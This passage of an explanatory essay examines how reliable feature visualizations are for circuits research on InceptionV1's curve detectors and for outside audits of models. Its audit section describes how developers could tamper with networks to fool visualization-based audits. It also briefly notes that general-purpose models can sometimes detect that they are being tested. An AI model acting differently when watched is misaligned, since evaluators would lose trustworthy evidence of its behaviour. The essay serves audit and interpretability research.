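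Only the study of feature accentuation included an exemplar, and accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher with the altered photograph than with the exemplar. The comparison was narrow, because participants saw only the unit's top exemplar and the researchers deliberately chose to explain images that were unlike it. It is also unclear whether the result would hold for other units. The published standard errors are about five points, twice the difference, so the significant p-value presumably reflects variation between participants and not between the 50 units. Counting ties, accuracy was highest with accentuation for 22 units, with no explanation for 17, and with the exemplar for 14.

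Exemplars might also be improved. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features whose exemplar-based descriptions differed most from their steering-based ones. A language model shown exemplars with heatmaps mistook background features for animals in 125 cases for Gemma 3's encoder. Hiding the inactive regions reduced this to 23, although the descriptions then did worse on some other measures. Hiding these regions may not help people, since partly blurred photographs did not help them in the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues.

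A direct comparison would take fairly little work. Researchers could make MACO and VITAL pictures of the ResNet-50 units from the 2023 comparison of nine models and test new participants on the published query images, with the original photographs as a second condition. They would have to exclude the query images from VITAL's reference images, and should include the harder queries, on which participants also do much worse when shown the photographs.

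## What the results mean for circuits research in vision models

Researchers also use feature visualizations to explain how units work together. The best-known attempt is the circuits program, which Olah and colleagues introduced in *Zoom In* with three claims they called speculative. The first is that neural networks consist of features people can understand, often single units but sometimes combinations of units in a layer. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Most of the evidence for these claims came from InceptionV1.

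Nobody can read an algorithm from a weight without knowing what the two connected units detect. In one example from circuits research, a mixed4c unit detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. A researcher who didn't know which earlier units detect windows and wheels would see only grids of numbers.

Feature visualizations supplied many of these names. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the 1,056 units of the network's first five layers into families and represented each unit by its visualization. They compared the visualization to a variable name in a program, because it replaces a number with something easier to remember but isn't meant to capture everything the unit does.

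Like a bad variable name in a program, a wrong label for a unit can mislead readers without changing what the circuit computes. The risk of at least one wrong label grows with the size of the circuit. If each label had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all the labels in a ten-unit circuit would be right only about 60 percent of the time.

### The evidence for curve detectors

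The program's main test case was a family of ten units in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and edges, with each unit responding to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them because they are only slightly more complex than edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these units really detect curves. The table also includes the attribution pictures from *Curve Detectors*.

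| Evidence | Finding | Does it depend on activation maximization? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | Optimized images show curves, even when the optimizer is rewarded for variety | Yes |
| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves in the expected orientation, weaker ones from flatter or tilted curves | No |
| Attribution pictures | The features that excited or inhibited a unit in a photograph form a curve | Partly, because an optimized image displays them |
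| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turns, one unit stops responding and the next one starts | No |
| Artificial curves | Each unit responds near its own orientation, whatever the curve's color | No |
| Incoming weights | Earlier line and curve detectors excite the unit | Partly, through the labels of the earlier units |
| Outgoing weights | Later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors | Partly, through the labels of the later units |
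| Hand-built replacements | Units with weights set by hand respond to artificial curves much as the originals do | No, for the comparison itself |

Only the visualizations in the first row depend entirely on activation maximization, and the case for curve detectors would be almost as strong without them.

Cammarata and colleagues used the visualizations and attribution pictures to argue that curves cause the activations, but the artificial curves are better evidence. The researchers drew simple curves, varied their orientation and radius, and measured the response, which reached 24 standard deviations above the unit's average. Nothing else in the image changed, so this is a much more precise intervention than covering part of a photograph. They also drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves. The strongest response rose at each step, which suggests that the units don't respond to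 just any line with the right tilt. However, barely perceptible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The weights fit this account. An early curve detector excites a later one of similar orientation at every point along the curve, and inhibits one that faces the opposite way. These units are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace the connections back to the input. Researchers also measured how the earlier curve detectors respond to different orientations, which makes mislabeling less likely. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used what they had learned to build curve detectors by hand that approximated the originals over a range of radii and orientations. A match on artificial curves doesn't by itself show that the handmade and original detectors would respond alike to photographs.

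### Weak activations

Most descriptions of units rely on the photographs that activate them most, but Cammarata and colleagues examined the whole range for one curve detector, unit 379. It is active in 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata labeled more than 800 images, sampled from different levels of activation, without seeing the activations. Let *p*(*a*) be how common an activation *a* is, and *c*(*a*) the share of images at that level that show a curve, perfect or imperfect, in roughly the right orientation. The share of the unit's total activation that comes from curves is then

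$$\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,c(a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da},$$

which came to 55 percent.

The other 45 percent came from images in which Cammarata saw no such curve. The researchers attribute this share to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Labeling errors are likely, since Cammarata began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, but the researchers' main evidence is the attribution pictures, which show faint curves in many of these images.

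To make such a picture, the program multiplies the previous layer's activations by the curve detector's weights and optimizes an image to match the result. The weights are arranged in a curve, so the picture might look curved even for a photograph of gravel. A better test would be to erase the supposed curve from the photograph and measure the activation again, which wouldn't require a visualization.

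### Units that received less attention

Few other units have been studied this closely. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 1,056 early units got only a few minutes of investigation, and that they have little confidence in some of the families. Yet *Curve Detectors* calls a visualization and a set of dataset examples together strong evidence of what a unit does. It reports that the basics of curve detectors were clear at first glance, and months of testing confirmed that first impression. But this is one success with an unusually simple family, so it doesn't show how often a first glance is right.

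The experiments with human participants give reason for doubt, because people often chose the wrong photograph after seeing a unit's visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded from their study of partly covered photographs that visualizations convey less causal understanding than people had thought. Someone who has studied the network for thousands of hours may do better, but the participants' experience made little measurable difference.

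The objection that researchers hand-pick the units they study is weaker, since participants found randomly chosen units only slightly harder to match with photographs than hand-picked ones. But a unit that is easy to match can still have the wrong label.

Some labels in the circuits papers needed correction. Unit 406 of mixed4a looked like an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. In mixed3a, later units often use the "triangle detectors" just to detect several edges at once. "Triangle" may correctly describe what activates these units most, but it poorly describes their role in the network.

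Two other negative results matter less for the program. One is that InceptionV1 processes visualizations and photographs differently, but this finding concerns units in the last layer, far from the curve detectors. The other comes from manipulated networks, including those with manipulated circuits. These show what someone can do deliberately, but nobody tampered with InceptionV1 before the circuits researchers studied it.

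### Exploration and confirmation

Defenders of circuits research can reply that visualizations only suggested hypotheses, which other tests then confirmed. Circuits researchers had recommended combining methods from the start. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned in 2017 that optimized images may show only one facet of what a unit responds to. A year later, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that visualizing neurons had not shown how those neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

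This is a good reply for curve detectors. It is less convincing for units that were otherwise tested only by looking at the photographs that activate them most, because a researcher who has just seen a picture of a curve will tend to find curves in the photographs. Cammarata's labeling was a better test because it was done with the activations hidden, so it could have shown that strong activations had nothing to do with curves.

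Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods, such as dataset examples (although these can be manipulated too). Circuits researchers studied curve detectors in much the same way. The disagreement is about the claim in *Zoom In* that a visualization "establishes a causal link", which the manipulated networks show is too strong.

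Sharkey and colleagues apply the same rule to interpretability research in general. They treat any description of a unit as a hypothesis, and say that researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions. Several kinds of test could confirm one:

- predicting the unit's activations on new inputs, or the effect of removing it
- explaining the network's unusual mistakes
- building a working replacement by hand, for which they cite the curve detectors
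- using the description to achieve a practical goal, ideally better than other methods do

They also say that a hypothesis fails if a different method leads to a different description. By that standard, photographs refuted the first description of unit 406.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend qualitative evidence. They point out that young sciences often begin with it, and that cells were discovered qualitatively long before anyone used cell counts in medicine. This is a fair defense of looking at pictures, but researchers still need to check their interpretations. The charts of responses to artificial curves also take some judgment to read, but they are convincing because the researchers chose what to draw and the units could have failed to respond.

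Researchers could fairly easily find out how reliable the quick labels are, because the list of early units and their families is available for download. They could draw 100 units at random and test each label on artificial images, or on photographs from the whole range of activations. This would estimate the share of correct labels to within about ten percentage points.

### Claims that survive without visualizations

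Researchers could show without feature visualizations that the ten mixed3b units respond to curves and prefer different orientations. They could also show that earlier line and curve detectors drive these units, if they identified the earlier units by other means. Photographs are enough to show that unit 55 of mixed4e responds to both cats and cars. But Olah and colleagues used visualizations to argue that the unit isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, so that claim needs another test.

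*Zoom In*'s account of dog heads is less secure. It describes separate pathways, over three layers, for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other and then feed into units that respond to both. The weights are real, but the interpretation depends on labels for units that are much further from the pixels than curve detectors are. The paper proposes a suitable test, predicting what will happen when someone edits the weights, but leaves it for a later article.

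The broader claim that most units are understandable is the most vulnerable to these results. It is based on thousands of hours of studying units, which relied heavily on visualizations, and testing a few families of units cannot establish it.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the evidence that different networks form similar circuits was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in several convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends this to a vision transformer, in which line detectors combine into a curve detector and then into a more complex one, much as in InceptionV1. The agreement is notable because the two designs are very different, but it concerns a simple shape in early layers and is little evidence that networks form similar circuits for dog heads or cars.

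### Whether the unit is the right thing to label

Recent work has changed the account of curve detectors more than doubts about visualizations have. Measurements showed gaps in the orientations covered by the ten units, which had been thought to cover all of them. Gorton found additional curve features with a sparse autoencoder and used artificial curves to show that they fill several of the gaps. The autoencoder also split a unit that responds to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Even perfect visualizations of every unit would therefore have missed some of what the layer detects. Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the highest, but presented the results as examples rather than as a systematic test.

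For mixed3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder on one of the layer's parallel branches, assuming that features tend to stay within a branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) supports this assumption with evidence that branches with the same filter size contain similar features across layers.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that separate curve features are parts of a larger structure. Their method groups directions into blocks, so that one feature can vary in several ways at once. One block of 16 directions responded to curves in every orientation, and as an artificial curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Three wave patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn, accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation. If they are right, each unit responds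 to one section of the loop. Its visualization may correctly show a curve at one angle, but it can't show how the angles are related.

*Zoom In* allowed for features made of several units, so this doesn't refute the program, but it counts against giving every unit its own label. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice between units, combinations and circuits as a hypothesis too. They also distinguish information a layer contains from information the network uses. The loop shows how mixed3b represents orientation. To test whether later layers use this representation, researchers could move the activity to a different point on the loop, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the circle and spiral detectors respond as they would to a rotated curve.

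## Using visualizations to audit someone else's model

A regulator or outside evaluator auditing a company's model has to allow for deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. The company trained the model, so it could have shaped what an explanation of it shows, and it may have a motive, because a bad result could lose the company a sale or delay a release. Nobody had a reason to disguise what was inside InceptionV1 when researchers chose it for the circuits program. Auditors also usually have less information than researchers studying a network they trained themselves, who can go back to their own data and code to find out why they misread a visualization.

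### Proposals to use visualizations in audits

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) expected interpretability to become a key part of audits wherever AI could harm people's rights or welfare. An appendix lists feature visualization among the ways to explain a model's overall behavior, but they recommend research on interpretability for audits rather than any particular method. They warn that misleading explanations could lead to "unjustified trust". They also note that it is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because anyone who could already predict the model's behavior in all circumstances wouldn't need the explanation.

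In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggested including activation maximization in the testbeds for AI applications, and gave two examples of what it can uncover. In the first, they trained CaffeNet on photographs with the color channels in the wrong order, to imitate a software bug. Such a bug would affect the test images in the same way, so accuracy scores might not reveal it, but the visualizations showed the wrong colors. In the second, they optimized images until a captioning network described them as "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested that the network could mention a bird when none was present. The researchers confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph, which the network still described as containing one.

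Geirhos and colleagues consider a startup that wants to conceal some of its model's behavior from a regulator who uses feature visualization. The startup can change the model however it likes, but not the visualization method, its settings or the random starting image. The researchers had shown that someone can falsify visualizations under these conditions, so they conclude that the method is not reliable for audits by a third party that did not train the model. They add that the scenario "may rarely be plausible" and that they don't know whether it could become realistic.

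The caveat doesn't weaken the conclusion much. Audits exist partly so that people don't have to take a developer's word, and they still have to if the method works only when the developer is honest. Such a method can still reveal flaws the developer doesn't know about, such as the swapped colors.

### What each side controls

How much an auditor can trust a visualization depends on who controls the weights, the training records, the test images, and the explanation method and its settings.

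An auditor with a copy of the weights can compute every activation and visualization independently, whereas results sent by the company might come from a different model. The auditor can also record a hash of the weights and check later that the company is selling the same model. But a copy doesn't show what the company did to the weights before handing them over, and every manipulated network described earlier would still produce its false visualizations when the auditor ran it.

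Training records could help with that, because a complete record would include any stage of training that served only to change the visualizations. Brundage and colleagues recommended developing standards for audit trails, which are traceable logs of how people built and operated a system. Auditors often have less than a complete record. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), even auditors who can see a model's weights, source code and training procedure typically can't see its training data. The developer also usually supplies the records and could leave out a step.

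The most thorough check would be to repeat the training and compare the results. For a large model this would be extremely expensive, and a new run would probably not reproduce the same hidden units. The auditor could still compare the output units, since each one stands for the same category in both networks. Even if the auditor had trained the network, knowing what activates a unit most strongly doesn't guarantee anything about how it responds to other inputs.

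Independent test images prevent the company from choosing photographs that make the model look good, or from training on the ones the auditor will use. They also make it harder to fake natural exemplars. If someone has only raised a unit's response to a few particular photographs, those photographs won't mislead an auditor whose collection doesn't include them. But suitable images may be hard to get. Team-NB, an association of the organizations that certify medical devices in Europe, writes in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, independent data for additional tests. It also writes that the planned European Health Data Space won't be fully in place when the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

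The auditor also has to keep the images secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) addresses both the evaluator's need to protect the tests and the company's wish to protect its model, and considers cryptography and special hardware as solutions. Even a secret collection may not include the images on which the model misbehaves.

Controlling the visualization settings gives an auditor only limited protection, because the startup in the example can deceive the regulator without controlling them. An auditor who uses several unannounced methods is harder to fool, although some false pictures have survived a change of method. But because the settings affect how a visualization looks, an auditor who tries enough of them may eventually get a picture that seems to confirm a suspicion. Auditors should therefore choose their settings before they see any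 results, and publish them.

### Comparing visualizations with photographs

If a unit's visualization agrees with its natural exemplars, an auditor can rule out any manipulation that changed only one of them. The agreement is not conclusive, because researchers have altered both together and because both show only the unit's strongest responses.

Disagreement between a unit's visualization and its exemplars is also ambiguous, because it can occur in unaltered networks. If one in five visualizations from unaltered networks doesn't seem to fit the exemplars, about 20 of every 100 units in an honest company's network would look suspicious. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate a unit further, not proof of tampering.

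An auditor who checks only a sample of units can also easily miss a small manipulation. If a network has 10,000 units and the company has altered 512 of them, a random sample of 100 will include at least one altered unit with a probability of about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{512}{10{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 0.995.$$

If the company has altered just one unit, the auditor's sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. A company with something specific to hide might need to alter only a few units, and the auditor might not notice anything wrong with an altered unit even if it is in the sample.

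### Testing what the model does

Many audit questions are about behavior, such as how often a system misses a tumor or whether it recognizes some groups of people less accurately than others. An auditor can answer these by running the model on suitable images and counting its mistakes, whatever its visualizations show. When researchers made AlexNet's exemplars look more balanced by gender, the gap in recognition rates remained, so comparing those rates would have exposed the bias.

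This is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends black-box access, which lets an auditor run the model and see its outputs, as the minimum for any audit. The paper describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true for the inputs the auditor tried, provided the company sells the same model it submitted.

Behavioral tests also allow an auditor to state how much is still uncertain. If a model makes no serious mistakes on *n* randomly chosen images, then with 95 percent confidence its true rate of serious mistakes *p* satisfies

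$$(1-p)^n\ge 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 10,000 images, the rate is at most about 0.03 percent. Visualizations provide no comparable figure, but this one applies only to images like those in the sample. If a small sticker on an object makes the classifier fail and no test image contains the sticker, the test will not reveal the problem. A visualization might reveal it, as the pictures of empty branches revealed the captioning network's flaw. The auditor could then test photographs with and without the sticker. If the visualizations show nothing unusual, the auditor has learned very little.

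Another weakness of behavioral tests is that current general-purpose models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates such models, argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. This is a good argument for access, but not for any particular way of interpreting those internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on such interpretations for safety.

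### Access to internals under European rules

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Developers of the most advanced models can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules for these models.

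The chapter requires companies to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find an evaluator. Evaluators must receive adequate access, including, "as appropriate," access to activations and gradients, as well as relevant training data and test sets. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Companies may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep test images secret.

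The chapter doesn't mention feature visualizations or require evidence from any interpretability method. Its examples of evaluation methods, such as benchmarks and adversarial testing, mostly concern a model's behavior. It lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk and cites readable reasoning traces as one way to make an evaluation more accurate. It also requires evaluations to be reproducible. An auditor could meet this requirement with a visualization by recording the settings and the starting image, but an inaccurate visualization can be reproducible too.

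Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and they propose three levels of access. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how exemplars and visualizations work.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations |
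|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run the model and see its outputs | At most for output units | At most for output units, by a slow search |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as activations | Yes, where activations are available | By a slow search |
| White-box | Also compute gradients and retrain the model | Yes | Yes |

The slow search is activation maximization without gradients, which would take 10,000 runs of the model for each unit at the scale of the earlier example. Charnock and colleagues associate white-box access with the most ambitious of the code's standards, and suggest it when a model's capabilities have jumped sharply or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. They report that in practice evaluators often get only black-box access, along with information they can't verify. Two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet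 4.5.

High-risk systems, which can include image classifiers in medical devices, may need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether products meet legal requirements. Under the European Commission's published text of Annex VII of the Act, a notified body that isn't satisfied with the developer's tests must carry out its own. It can access the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request. These provisions don't mention visualizations either.

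This order doesn't suit feature visualizations, which are most useful early in an investigation, when they can suggest what to test. A notified body could usually make them only after its other tests were inconclusive. Earlier access would let it use a suspicious picture to design a behavioral test, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the missing bird.

Auditors should report what access they had. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods. The code requires companies to describe the access they gave outside evaluators, or to have the evaluators describe it. When an audit uses visualizations, a useful description would also state who computed them, who chose the settings and the comparison photographs, and whether the auditor had independent evidence of how the company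 trained the model.

The startup scenario is probably less likely for now because no regulator requires visualizations, so a company gains little by falsifying them. If regulators began to accept visualizations as proof of safety, companies would have a much stronger reason to falsify them.
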